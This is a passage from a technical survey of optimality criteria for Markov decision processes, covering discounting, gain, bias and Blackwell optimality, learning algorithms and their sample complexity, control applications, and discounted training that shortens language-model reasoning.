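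If the criteria disagree, the choice depends on what the rewards mean and how long the process will run. Discounting fits problems where a later reward is worth less. Dewanto and Gallagher mention inflation and impatience as reasons for this, besides interest and the risk that the process stops. They call discounting artificial when none of these reasons applies and γ serves only to keep the sums finite.

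The discount factor also depends on the length of a step. Interest of 5 per cent a year corresponds to γ = 0.952 for yearly decisions and γ = 0.9999944 for hourly ones. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) accordingly treats the discount factor as part of the objective and distinguishes it from the sampling interval. An engineer who doubles the number of decisions per hour has to replace γ with its square root to keep the same preference between present and future rewards.

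*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues, 2024) derives γ from the expected lifetime of an industrial process. If the controller acts once an hour and the process has a 70 per cent chance of lasting at least 20 years, or 175,200 steps, then γ to the power 175,200 is 0.7. This makes γ about 0.999998 and the mean lifetime about 56 years. At the same sampling rate, a γ of 0.99 would give a mean lifetime of 100 hours.

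A constant γ also implies that the chance of ending is the same in every state and after every action. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that this may be inaccurate, for example when a robot can damage itself by moving too fast. It is then better to add a terminal state and give each action its own probability of leading there.

The assumption that a rational decision-maker should use one fixed discount factor needs justification. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) derives a more general rule from seven axioms for rational choice over time. Under this rule, the discount factor can depend on the state and action, and it can exceed 1 at some steps, provided that there is discounting in the long run. Pitis also shows that there is a unique model with fixed γ < 1 whose optimal values match the utility of the optimal policy, but value and utility can differ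 for other policies.

### Gain for long operation, bias for the way there

Without a reason to discount, the gain is the natural score for a process that will run for a long time. How long is long enough depends on the biases, because the total reward over T steps can differ from T times the gain by up to the span of the bias. A policy whose gain is higher by Δ is therefore certain to be ahead after T steps if

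T·Δ > span(h) + span(h′)

where h and h′ are the biases of the two policies. With spans of 50 each and a gain difference of 0.01, this takes 10,000 steps. If the controller acts once a minute, that is about a week, and if it acts once a day, more than 27 years.

The ladder model from the previous section shows that a gain-optimal policy can perform very badly over a shorter period. In the five-state version, the gain-optimal policy keeps trying to climb, although only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. A decision-maker who will stop after 5,000 steps does better by never trying, because each attempt costs 1 and the prize is worth less than 5,000.

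Bias optimality fits when the process runs long enough for the gain to come first, but reward lost while starting up or recovering from a disturbance also matters. It also fits tasks that end. If every policy eventually reaches a terminal state that earns 0, all gains are 0 and the bias is the expected total reward of the task. Every policy is then gain-optimal, so choosing among them requires bias or Blackwell optimality.

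Dewanto and Gallagher propose another approach for tasks that people repeat, such as games. They replace the terminal state with one that resets the process to a starting state, and then maximise the gain. On two test tasks, a program that learned this way reached the same performance as one that maximised total reward, but sooner. They conclude that maximising the gain in the modified process gives the same optimal policy as maximising total reward in the original.

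This conclusion doesn't hold in general, because the gain of the repeated task is reward per step, while the total is reward per attempt. Suppose one way of playing earns 1 in one step and another earns 3 in ten steps, and each attempt is followed by a one-step reset. The longer game has the higher total, but its gain is 3/11, compared with 1/2 for the shorter game. The criteria agree in Dewanto and Gallagher's grid-navigation task because both are highest for the shortest route. Each move has reward −1 except the last, which has reward 1, so a route of L moves earns 2 − L in total and (2 − L)/(L + 1) per step. Total reward is the right criterion when the number of attempts is fixed, and gain is the right one when the available time is fixed.

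### The dispute over discounting in reinforcement learning

Most reinforcement learning programs maximise discounted reward, even in continuing tasks where no one can name an interest rate or a chance of termination. The case against this practice starts from the identity g = (1−γ)P*v from the previous section. For a policy with one recurrent class, every row of P* equals the stationary distribution μ, so

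Σ μ(s) v(s) = g/(1−γ), for every γ from 0 up to but not including 1

A policy's discounted value, averaged over states according to how often the policy visits them in the long run, equals its gain times a constant that depends only on γ. Ranking policies by this average therefore gives the same order as ranking them by gain, for every discount factor, even γ = 0.

The two-state recurrent model shows why this identity does not make discount-optimal policies gain-optimal. The discounted criterion compares policies state by state, while the average value weights each state by how often the policy visits it. At γ = 0.5, the values of states 1 and 2 are (5.33, 2.67) under a and (4.8, 2.4) under b. Policy a is better in both states, but both average values are 4 because b spends more time in state 1, where values are higher. If b earns 3.3 instead of 3, its values are (5.28, 2.64), still below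 those of a, but its average value is 4.4.

Solms makes the same point for costs with invented numbers. One policy has expected costs of 1, 2 and 3 from the three states, lower than the other policy's 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1. But it spends 80 per cent of its time in the most expensive state, so its average cost is 2.7, against 1.4 for the other policy. Solms acknowledges choosing the stationary distributions to produce this result, but the model in which b earns 3.3 shows that the same result can occur in a real decision process.

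Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, use the identity in an argument about problems with too many states for a table. In these problems, a program uses function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula that has a limited number of adjustable parameters. The formula can represent only some policies, usually not including the one that is best from every state. The program should then find the best policy the formula can represent, but comparing policies state by state may not identify one.

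For example, suppose that a program can't distinguish states X and Y, so it must take the same action in both. Whatever it does, the next state is X or Y with probability 1/2 each. Going left earns 1 in X and 0 in Y, and going right earns 0 in X and 2 in Y. At γ = 0.5, the values of X and Y are (1.5, 0.5) for left and (1, 3) for right. Left is better from X and right is better from Y, so the discounted criterion doesn't rank the two policies. The gain is 1/2 for left and 1 for right, so right is better under the average criterion.

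A program therefore needs a single number for each policy, and Naik and colleagues consider several ways to get one from discounted values:

- Averaging over the starting states gives too much weight to the beginning of a process that never ends, and the process may never return to those states.
- Averaging over the stationary distribution gives g/(1−γ), so the discount factor plays no part in the objective.
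- Letting γ go to 1 also gives the gain.

They conclude that the discount factor is at most a setting of the algorithm and that researchers should maximise average reward. They also warn against reading the identity as a description of common algorithms, which choose the action with the highest discounted value in each state rather than maximise the stationary average. In their example, one choice earns 1 immediately and the other earns 2 several steps later, and a low discount factor makes such an algorithm choose the 1. If both choices lead round a loop of five steps and the 2 arrives on the last step, the algorithm chooses the 2 only when 2γ⁴ > 1, or γ > 0.84, although that choice has twice the gain.

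*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats the argument and adds that discounted solutions are sensitive to the distribution of starting states. The argument applies only to restricted sets of policies. In a finite model where the program can represent every policy, for each γ some policy is best from every state, so the discounted problem is well defined.

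The starting-state objective is also a valid optimisation problem, since it gives each policy one number, and it has an average-reward interpretation. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) considers a process that jumps back to its starting state with probability 1−γ after each step. The time between jumps is 1/(1−γ) steps on average, and the expected reward collected in that time is the discounted value from the starting state. The gain of the restarting process is therefore (1−γ) times that value. In the four-state model with γ = 0.8 and restarts at A, quick earns 10 every five steps on average, for a gain of 2, while early has a gain of 1.4. Quick is the right choice if the process restarts this often, but Naik and colleagues object that continuing tasks don't restart.

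Average reward doesn't always rank restricted policies either. A policy with several recurrent classes can have different gains from different starting states, so each of two policies may be better from a different state. Naik and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the long-run distribution doesn't depend on the starting state. Bias, like discounted value, can also rank two policies differently from different states. If going right in Y earns 1 instead of 2, left and right both have a gain of 1/2, and their biases are (1/2, −1/2) and (−1/2, 1/2). Neither is then bias-optimal among the policies that the program can represent.

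The identity also requires a constant discount factor γ. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) derives the identity and shows that it fails when γ depends on the transition, as when a task ends at some transitions and continues at others. The factor then stays inside the average and weights rewards differently, so it can change which policy is best.

Some researchers defend an artificial discount factor as useful even if it doesn't belong in the objective. Discounted methods work on every class of model, and Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a lower γ also makes estimates from random samples less variable. They describe a 2008 analysis by Petrik and Scherrer, according to which a γ below the Blackwell threshold can improve the result when rewards are rare, because it may reduce the error in the estimated values by more than it distorts the objective.

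Dewanto and Gallagher still favour average reward for continuing tasks. In their navigation test, a learning program found the optimal gain only with γ above about 0.83, and higher factors made it slower. They also point out that researchers usually judge a trained program by its undiscounted reward, so maximising discounted reward trains it on a different objective from the one used to judge it. The remark about recurrent models weakens another of their arguments, that the gain needs no refinement in such models, but it doesn't affect the argument about how programs are judged.

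### How control engineers choose

Control engineers usually minimise costs such as energy, time or money, and they also want the system to be stable, meaning that it returns to normal operation after a disturbance. Reinhardt and colleagues consider gain-optimal policies "arguably not highly suitable in practice" because several can exist, some of them wasteful at the start, and because the gain does not account for money being worth more now than later. They prefer discounting, with γ very close to 1, because it addresses both problems, whereas bias addresses only the first.

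A simplified energy storage problem from the same chapter shows the effect of a smaller γ. The controller buys energy at a price of 2 and sells it at a price of 1, and random surpluses and shortages change the amount in store. Without discounting, selling a unit that the controller will have to buy back later loses 1. With γ = 0.99, the cost of buying it back k steps later counts as 2 · 0.99ᵏ, which is less than 1 from the 69th step on. The discounted controller therefore has a reason to sell energy that it won't need for at least 69 steps, although this raises the long-run average cost.

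Discounting can also make a controller unstable when costs have no upper limit. Zanon, Gros and Palladino (2021), in *Stability-Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using MPC*, explain that a discounted sum stays finite even if the cost grows forever, provided it grows by a factor of less than 1/γ per step. Suppose a deviation s from the target grows by 10 per cent per step without correction, a correction of size a costs a², and the deviation costs 0.001s² per step. The best undiscounted controller shrinks the deviation by about 10 per cent per step. With γ = 0.8, the best controller corrects so little that the deviation grows by about 8 per cent per step.

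Engineers often use model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly plans a few steps ahead with a model of the system and carries out only the first step of each plan. The theory of stability is most mature for the undiscounted version, so Zanon and colleagues convert the discounted problem into an undiscounted one. In terms of rewards, they replace r(s, a) by

r(s, a) − (1−γ) Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

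where V is the optimal discounted value. The discounted optimality equation then becomes the bias equation with a gain of 0 and with V as the relative value function. Over a finite horizon, the new problem has the same optimal policy as the old one if the controller receives V(s) as a final reward for ending in state s. Over an infinite horizon, the final reward is unnecessary if the expected value of V approaches the same number from every starting state. This condition fails in the four-state model at γ = 0.8, where V is 5 in B and 0 in C.

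The controller can then search only among stabilising policies. It finds the discount-optimal policy if that policy is stabilising, and the best stabilising policy otherwise. Bahari Kordabad, Zanon and Gros (2022), in *Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control*, extend the conversion to controllers that plan with an inaccurate model. They choose rewards that cancel the model's errors, which requires knowing the optimal values in advance. In practice, they give the controller adjustable costs and tune them with reinforcement learning.

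Engineers who plan routes for robots often reject discounting. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, call the discount factor arbitrary and of little meaning in engineering, and prove conditions under which it prevents a robot from reaching its goal. Suppose each step has a cost of 1 if the robot waits, 2 if it moves, and 0 after it reaches the goal. Reaching a goal k moves away has a discounted cost of 2(1−γᵏ)/(1−γ), and waiting forever has a discounted cost of 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, waiting forever has the lower cost if the goal is seven or more moves away. Without discounting, waiting forever has infinite cost, so the robot always sets off. Georgiev and colleagues recommend measuring the true cost in time or energy and ending the task at the goal, which keeps the total finite without a discount factor.

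## Learning these policies from data

The algorithms described so far need the exact rewards and transition probabilities. A learner with only samples can estimate both and solve the estimated model, but a small error in the estimates can change which policy is optimal. Finer criteria such as bias optimality are the most sensitive to these errors, because they matter only when policies tie on a coarser criterion such as gain, and estimates almost never reproduce an exact tie.

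### One unknown reward

In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman demonstrate the problem using the two-state model in which "settle in s₁" and "settle in s₂" tie on gain. They change the reward for staying in s₂ from 2 to 2 + θ, where θ is a small unknown number, and add random noise with variance 1 to every observed reward.

- If θ < 0, only settle in s₁ is gain-optimal.
- If θ > 0, only settle in s₂ is gain-optimal.
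- If θ = 0, both are gain-optimal, but only settle in s₁ is bias-optimal.

For every θ there is exactly one bias-optimal policy, but that policy changes at θ = 0. Suppose θ is 0 and the learner returns the best policy of the estimated model. The learner's estimate of θ is positive half the time, however many samples it has, so it returns the wrong policy with probability 1/2.

The learner can't become certain that θ is 0 either. A million samples locate θ to within about 0.001, so θ could still be slightly positive or slightly negative. Suppose a learner could stop when θ = 0 and recommend settle in s₁ with 95 per cent confidence. If θ were positive but tiny, its data would look almost the same, so it would still recommend settle in s₁ almost as often, even though settle in s₂ would be the right answer.

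The Blackwell threshold is also discontinuous at θ = 0. It is 2/(2+θ) for small positive θ, or 0.9995 for θ = 0.001, but at θ = 0 it is 0 because settle in s₁ is then the only discount-optimal policy for every γ. A learner therefore can't estimate the threshold from data and solve one discounted problem with γ above it.

### Treating near ties as ties

Boone and Tuynman's learning algorithm treats actions as tied if the estimates put them close enough together. It works for any order of optimality and repeats these steps:

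1. Choose an action at random in the current state, and record the reward and the next state.
2. Update the estimated model.
3. Run policy iteration for the desired order on the estimated model. After t steps, let an action pass the earlier optimality equations if it comes within t^(−1/4) of the maximum.
4. Recommend one of the resulting policies.

The tolerance shrinks more slowly than the estimation errors, which fall roughly like t^(−1/2). After 10,000 steps the tolerance is 0.1, while the estimated rewards in the two-state model are off by about 0.02. The estimated differences between true ties therefore eventually fall within the tolerance, and real differences eventually exceed it because it also goes to 0. Boone and Tuynman prove that in every communicating model the probability of a wrong recommendation goes to 0 at every order of optimality, including Blackwell optimality.

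If θ = 0.01, the algorithm treats the two policies as tied until the tolerance falls below about 0.01, which takes around 100 million steps. Until then, a learner looking for a bias-optimal policy chooses *settle* in s₁, which earns 0.01 less per step.

### When a learner can stop

The algorithm above never reports that its current recommendation is right. A learner with a guarantee would have to stop at some point and be correct with probability at least 1−δ in every communicating model. Boone and Tuynman prove that it can stop in finite time only in models with a single Bellman-optimal policy, which here means that the policy's own gain and bias satisfy the optimality equations. The condition is the same whether the learner wants a gain-optimal, bias-optimal or Blackwell-optimal policy. The proof that several Bellman-optimal policies prevent stopping goes as follows:

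1. Suppose that the learner stops in a model M and recommends a policy. It has made only finitely many observations, so in any model close enough to M it would recommend the same policy almost as often. Its guarantee covers those models too, so some policy must be optimal in all models near M.
2. Take any Bellman-optimal policy π of M that has a single recurrent class, and slightly lower the reward of every action that π does not use. The gain and bias of π stay the same, and every other action now scores strictly lower in the bias equation. This makes π the only Bellman-optimal policy.
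3. Give every action a small probability of jumping to a random state, and adjust the rewards so that each action keeps its score in the bias equation. All states are now recurrent under every policy. An action with a lower score may have caused a single loss before, but now the loss recurs and lowers the gain. This makes π the only gain-optimal policy, and so the only optimal policy at every order.
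4. If M has several Bellman-optimal policies, at least two of them have a single recurrent class. Steps 2 and 3 can make either one the only optimal policy with an arbitrarily small change to M. No policy is then optimal in all nearby models, which contradicts step 1.

At θ = 0, the policy that settles in s₁ and the policy that settles in s₂ are both Bellman-optimal. Although either policy would be correct, even an algorithm designed only to find a gain-optimal policy can't stop in this case.

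Having several gain-optimal policies does not by itself prevent a learning algorithm from stopping. Suppose that staying in state X earns 1, leaving X for state Y earns 0, and Y has two actions that return to X, one earning 0 and the other −1. A policy that stays in X has the optimal gain whichever action it takes in Y. Only the policy that takes the action earning 0 is Bellman-optimal, and no small change to the model makes the other action better.

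In the other direction, a unique Bellman-optimal policy in a communicating model always has a single recurrent class, and every other action scores strictly lower. Boone and Tuynman calculate a radius within which all models have the same unique Bellman-optimal policy. It is the smaller of 1/α and

(smallest shortfall of another action) / ((1 + 4α)(2 + span(h)))

where α is the longest expected time that the policy needs to reach a suitably chosen recurrent state. The learner stops when the error bound on its estimates is smaller than the radius of the estimated model. If θ = −0.1 and we rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, the radius is about 0.003, and the learner needs about 5 million samples of each action for 95 per cent confidence. Testing directly whether staying in s₂ earns less than staying in s₁ would take fewer than 10,000, so the rule is very cautious. How few samples would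 be enough is an open question.

The result extends Boone and Gaujal's *Identification of Blackwell Optimal Policies for Deterministic MDPs* (2023), which covers models without random transitions and requires that only one cycle has the highest average reward and only one policy is bias-optimal. The two-state model at θ = 0 meets only the second condition. Boone and Gaujal also show that both conditions hold with probability 1 if the expected rewards are drawn from a continuous distribution. Although exact ties are therefore exceptional, near ties can easily occur, and the number of samples needed grows without limit as θ approaches 0.

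### How many samples a nearly gain-optimal policy takes

A learner that accepts a small loss in gain avoids this difficulty. If θ = 0.001, both settling policies are within 0.001 of the optimal gain, so the learner need not tell them apart. The usual goal is to find, with probability at least 1−δ, a policy whose gain is within ε of the optimum from every state. Most results assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the learner has a simulator that samples next states for any state and action.

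In a weakly communicating model with N states and K actions per state, the required number of samples depends on the span of the optimal bias h. Discounting shows why:

1. A discount-optimal policy has a gain within (1−γ)·span(h) of the optimum. If 1−γ = ε/span(h), discounting therefore costs at most ε.
2. An error of ε in gain corresponds to an error of ε/(1−γ) in discounted value. In the worst case, learning a policy whose discounted value is within η of the best takes on the order of NK/((1−γ)³η²) samples. Setting η = ε/(1−γ) gives NK/((1−γ)ε²), or NK·span(h)/ε³.
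3. This is too pessimistic if the span is small, because the states then have similar values and it matters less which one comes next. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, use this to replace one factor of 1/(1−γ) with the span. The number of samples falls to the order of NK·span(h)/ε², up to logarithms.

The same paper shows that a general multichain model needs an additional term for the time the process may spend in transient states. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, November 2026) settled the weakly communicating case up to constant factors. On the order of NK·span(h)·log(NK/δ)/ε² samples are enough, and in the worst case necessary, for a learner that decides in advance how often to sample each action.

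### What the learner loses by not knowing the span

Step 1 of this argument uses the span to choose γ. If γ is too low, the policy may lose too much gain, and if γ is too high, the learner needs more samples. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2024) proves that no learner can estimate the span using a number of samples that depends only on N, K, the span and the desired accuracy.

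In one example, one state earns 1/2 per step and is quick to reach. Another earns R per step, but each attempt to reach it succeeds only with a small probability p. If R is slightly below 1/2, the quick state is best and the span is 1/2. If R is slightly above 1/2, the other state is best and the span is (1+p)R/p, or about 500 for p = 0.001. To estimate the span, the learner has to find out whether R is above 1/2, which takes more samples the closer R is to 1/2.

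Tuynman and colleagues instead estimate the diameter D, the largest expected travel time between two states when each trip uses its fastest policy. The diameter is at least as large as the span but can be far larger, for example when a state is hard to reach and not worth visiting. Their method finds a number between D and 4D and uses it in place of the span.

*Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) avoids estimating the span or the diameter. With m samples for each action in each state, its algorithm tries every γ for which 1/(1−γ) is a power of 2 between √m and m. For each γ it solves the estimated model and calculates a lower bound on the true gain of the resulting policy. The bound starts from (1−γ) times the smallest entry of the discounted value function V, since the gain is an average of (1−γ)V over the states that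 the process visits. It then subtracts an allowance for sampling error, which grows with the span of V. The algorithm keeps the policy with the highest bound, which also guarantees the learner a minimum gain. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs no more samples than an algorithm that is given the span. A second version doubles the sample until an upper bound on the optimal gain and a lower bound on the policy's gain differ by at most ε.

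The 2026 paper analyses an even simpler method, which computes a bias-optimal policy of the estimated model without any discounting. The number of samples it needs then depends on the diameter. Gain optimality in the estimated model would be a weaker safeguard. If a rare transition never appears in the sample, some recurrent states look transient, and a gain-optimal policy may lose reward in them. In the true model, the process keeps returning to those states, so the loss repeats.

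The table compares the methods for 100 states, 10 actions per state, ε = 0.01, a span of 50 and a diameter of 500. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large.

| Method | Must know the span | Order of samples | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting with γ chosen from the span | yes | NK·span(h)/ε² | 5 · 10⁸ |
| Estimating the diameter, then discounting | no | NK·D/ε² + N²K·D² | 3 · 10¹⁰ |
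| Trying many values of γ | no | NK·span(h)/ε² | 5 · 10⁸ |
| Bias-optimal policy of the estimated model | no | NK·D/ε² | 5 · 10⁹ |

Zurek and Chen's comparison of earlier results also includes a 2025 method by Lee, Bravo and Cominetti. The number of samples it uses grows with the square of the span and is 2.5 · 10¹⁰ in this example.

Without a simulator, the learner must reach a state before it can sample there. Tuynman and colleagues prove that in this setting no bound polynomial in N, K, 1/ε and the span holds for all models. They give an algorithm that needs on the order of NK·D²/ε² steps.

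### Regret in communicating models

A learner that acts while it learns also loses reward. Its regret after T steps is T·g minus the reward it has collected, where g is the optimal gain. Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, showed that regret in weakly communicating models is at most of order span(h)·N·√(KT), up to logarithms, for a learner that knows a bound on the span. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024), by Boone and Zhang, reduced this to √(span(h)·NKT), the best possible order, with an efficient algorithm that doesn't need to know the span. With 100 states and a span of 50, the newer bound is about 70 times lower.

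The improved bound holds only for very long runs. Zurek and Chen calculate that it seems to require on the order of N⁴⁰K²⁰·span(h)¹⁰ steps, which is more than 10¹⁸ for two states, two actions and a span of 1. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) proves that a learner that doesn't know the span unavoidably incurs initial regret on the order of span(h)²·NK.

The proof compares two models. In the first, a state that earns 1 per step takes a long time to reach, which gives a span of B. In the second, the span is only 1/2. To do well in the first model, a learner has to explore for a time proportional to B, but this exploration is wasted in the second. A learner that knew the span was at most 1/2 could rule out the first model immediately.

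These bounds describe the worst case over all models of a given size. For a fixed communicating model, regret can grow much more slowly. Boone gives an algorithm whose regret is c·log T plus smaller terms, where c is the lowest constant that any learner can achieve without specialising in particular models. The constant depends on how much regret it takes to rule out alternative models that match the true one on the recurrent parts of its gain-optimal policies but have different gain-optimal policies.

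For the two-state model with θ = −0.1, c is 24 if the learner knows where each move leads. A learner that settles in s₁ never sees what staying in s₂ earns, so it has to keep checking that θ is not positive. This takes about (2/θ²)·log T = 200·log T checks. Each check loses 0.1 of reward, for a total of 20·log T. The reward lost in travelling to s₂ is negligible if the visits are long. The learner must also check that moving back and forth doesn't earn more than 2 per step, which adds 4·log T.

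For smaller negative θ, c = 4 + 2/|θ|, which grows without limit as θ approaches 0. But at θ = 0 staying in s₂ is gain-optimal, so checking it adds no regret and c falls to 4. Boone proves that c can be discontinuous in this way. A learner therefore can't simply compute c from the estimated model, so the algorithm uses a smoothed version.

Low regret does not imply a good bias, because policies with the same gain differ in regret by only a bounded amount. For example, at θ = 0, the expected regret of a learner that always settles in s₂ never exceeds 2, although its policy is not bias-optimal.

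### Learning the bias by policy gradient

Some learning methods try to optimise the bias directly. A policy gradient method starts from a randomised policy with adjustable parameters, estimates from sample runs how each parameter affects the policy's score, and changes the parameters slightly in the direction that improves the score. In *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) apply this to the gain until it stops improving, and then to the bias. They use "nearly Blackwell-optimal" to mean bias-optimal.

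One motivating example is a two-state model from Puterman's textbook. The second state earns −1 at every step and the learner can never leave it, so every policy has a gain of −1. In the first state, the learner can either earn 10 and move to the second state, or earn 5 and move there with probability 1/2, otherwise staying. The first action has a bias of 11 and the second has a bias of 12, so the second is bias-optimal. With discount factor γ, the total discounted rewards, counted relative to the gain, are 11 and 6/(1 − γ/2), so the second action is better only if γ > 10/11. A learner that doesn't know the model can't calculate this threshold.

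The gradient of the bias is harder to estimate than that of the gain. It has two parts, one from the steps before the process reaches its long-run distribution and one from the steps after. Dewanto and Gallagher show that the learner can estimate the later part using y₁, the next term in Veinott's sequence. To keep the gain from falling too far during the second stage, they add a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the gain approaches a set minimum.

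The method requires a unichain model without periodic chains, and like most policy gradient methods, it may end at a local optimum. For multichain models, Yu and Heidt outline an alternative that approximates the optimal bias and uses the approximation to build a second average-reward problem. They expect gain-optimal policies of this second problem to be nearly bias-optimal in the original one.

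### Nearly Blackwell-optimal in value, but not gain-optimal

Another approach is to learn with a discount factor above the Blackwell threshold and accept a small error in discounted value. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the learned policy may not even be gain-optimal. Denis studies models with a small reward nearby and a large one far away.

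For example, suppose that staying put earns 0.01 per step and a state 100 steps away earns 1 per step. Going there is better when γ¹⁰⁰ > 0.01, or γ > 0.955. Both choices have the same discounted value at this threshold, so the difference falls below any fixed tolerance as γ approaches the threshold from above. A learner that stays put is then nearly optimal in discounted value but has a gain of 0.01 instead of 1. The difference in value is 0.17 at γ = 0.96 and about 36 at γ = 0.99.

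Denis tested this with delayed Q-learning, an algorithm that finds a policy within a chosen tolerance of the best discounted value with high probability. The threshold for γ in the test model was about 0.8472. When γ exceeded it by less than 10⁻¹⁰ and the tolerance was 0.05, all five runs ended in a policy that was not gain-optimal, after about 26 billion samples each. With γ = 0.85 and a tolerance of 0.1, all five runs found the Blackwell-optimal policy, after about 100 billion samples each. The algorithm's guarantee did not ensure this result, because the competing policies differed in value by only about 0.0025, far less than the tolerance.

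Boone and Gaujal argue that there is no notion of "near" Blackwell optimality, because the criterion ranks policies by one term after another.

### Shorter reasoning in language models

Language models that solve mathematical problems often write long reasoning before the answer, and each token (a word or piece of a word) takes time and computation. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) uses discounting to shorten this reasoning. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token. A checking program gives a reward of 1 at the end if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

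Let p be the probability of a correct answer and L the average length of the correct ones. For γ near 1 the discounted value is

p − (1−γ)·p·(L − 1) + terms of order (1−γ)²

Every answer ends, so all gains are 0. The bias is the accuracy p, and length first appears in the next term, y₁ = −pL, where L is the average length of correct answers. A bias-optimal policy therefore maximises accuracy regardless of length. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy maximises accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, has the shortest correct answers on average. This holds even if the model can represent only some policies, as long as that set is finite.

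Below the Blackwell threshold, discounting can trade accuracy for brevity. At γ = 0.9999, for example, shortening every answer by 100 tokens makes up for a drop in accuracy from 80 to about 79.2 per cent. Ayoub and colleagues therefore lower γ only as long as accuracy on the training problems stays at the undiscounted level. The training has four other features:

- Only the reward for a correct answer is discounted. A separate reward for correct formatting is not.
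- The discount counts only the reasoning tokens. Discounting the whole response lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1 percentage point on the GSM8K set of school problems, because the model sometimes left out formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.
- A penalty keeps the model close to a recent copy of itself. Without it, the model may learn to stop early and forget how to reason.
- Discounted training uses more sample answers per problem where necessary, so that both versions train on a similar number of tokens.

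Four open models from 2024 were trained with and without discounting. The table shows results for three of them on four sets of test problems.

| Model | Test | Accuracy without and with discounting (%) | Average tokens without and with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06, 91.07 | 218, 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87, 81.07 | 125, 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80, 64.55 | 491, 385 |
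| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48, 24.75 | 328, 258 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00, 19.33 | 1,264, 800 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.91, 35.67 | 1,060, 708 |

Responses became 13 to 22 per cent shorter on GSM8K and MATH, with almost no change in accuracy, and more than 30 per cent shorter for Phi-4. The higher accuracy on AIME 2025 was measured on only 30 problems. The fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, also gave shorter responses on all its tests, with a slight drop in accuracy only on OLYMPIAD.

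The experiments fit the theorem but don't show that training reached a Blackwell-optimal policy. Ayoub and colleagues reported only settings whose training accuracy matched the undiscounted accuracy, so the choice of γ favoured results that fit the theorem. In a separate test on GSM8K with Qwen3 1.7B, lower discount factors kept shortening the responses but could also reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts for discount factors below the threshold.

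## Models with infinitely many states, uncertain transitions or aversion to risk

All the results so far assume finitely many states and actions, one fixed set of transition probabilities, and a decision-maker who cares only about expected reward. If any of these assumptions fails, a model may have no Blackwell-optimal policy, and sometimes no gain-optimal policy either.

### An infinite model without a best policy

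A queue with unlimited waiting room has infinitely many states, one for each possible number of customers. *Average optimality for Markov decision processes in Borel spaces* recalls that a finite model always has a gain-optimal stationary policy, but a model with countably many states may have none. In a simple example without one, the states are 0, 1, 2 and so on. In state n, the decision-maker can either stop and earn n/(n+1) at every step forever, or earn 0 and move to state n+1.

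A policy that stops in state n has a gain of n/(n+1), and a policy that never stops has a gain of 0. The gain can be as close to 1 as we like, but no policy reaches 1. Choosing the stopping state at random doesn't help, because the resulting gain is an average of numbers below 1.

With a discount factor γ, stopping in n is worth n/((n+1)(1−γ)). Moving on and stopping in n+1 is worth γ(n+1)/((n+2)(1−γ)), which is more if

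γ > n(n+2)/(n+1)² = 1 − 1/(n+1)²

The right-hand side rises with n, so if moving one state further doesn't increase the discounted return, neither does moving several. The discount-optimal policy therefore stops in the first state where n+1 is at least 1/√(1−γ).

| γ | Stops in state | Gain | (1−γ) times the value of state 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.547 |
| 0.99 | 9 (tied with 10) | 0.9 | 0.822 |
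| 0.999 | 31 | 0.969 | 0.939 |
| 0.9999 | 99 (tied with 100) | 0.99 | 0.980 |

No policy is Blackwell-optimal. A policy that stops in state n is no longer discount-optimal once γ exceeds 1 − 1/(n+1)², and a policy that never stops has value 0 at every γ. The existence proof for finite models uses the last point below 1 at which two value curves cross. Here the best policy changes at γ = 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, so there is no last crossing.

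In any given state, moving on becomes the discount-optimal action once γ is close enough to 1, so the discount-optimal policies converge, state by state, to the policy that always moves on. Their gains tend to 1, but the limiting policy has gain 0. Xia, Guo and Cao (2020), in *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes*, guarantee an optimal stationary policy for models in which the set of policies is compact and the gain changes continuously with the policy. This example fails the continuity condition.

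The optimality equations also give the wrong policy. In the states where the decision-maker has not yet stopped, their solution is g = 1 and h(n) = n, since 1 + n = 0 + (n+1). Only moving on preserves the optimal gain, so the policy that attains both maxima never stops. Such a policy earns Tg + h − Pᵀh over T steps. The last term stays bounded in a finite model, but here it equals T when starting from state 0, so the total is T + 0 − T = 0.

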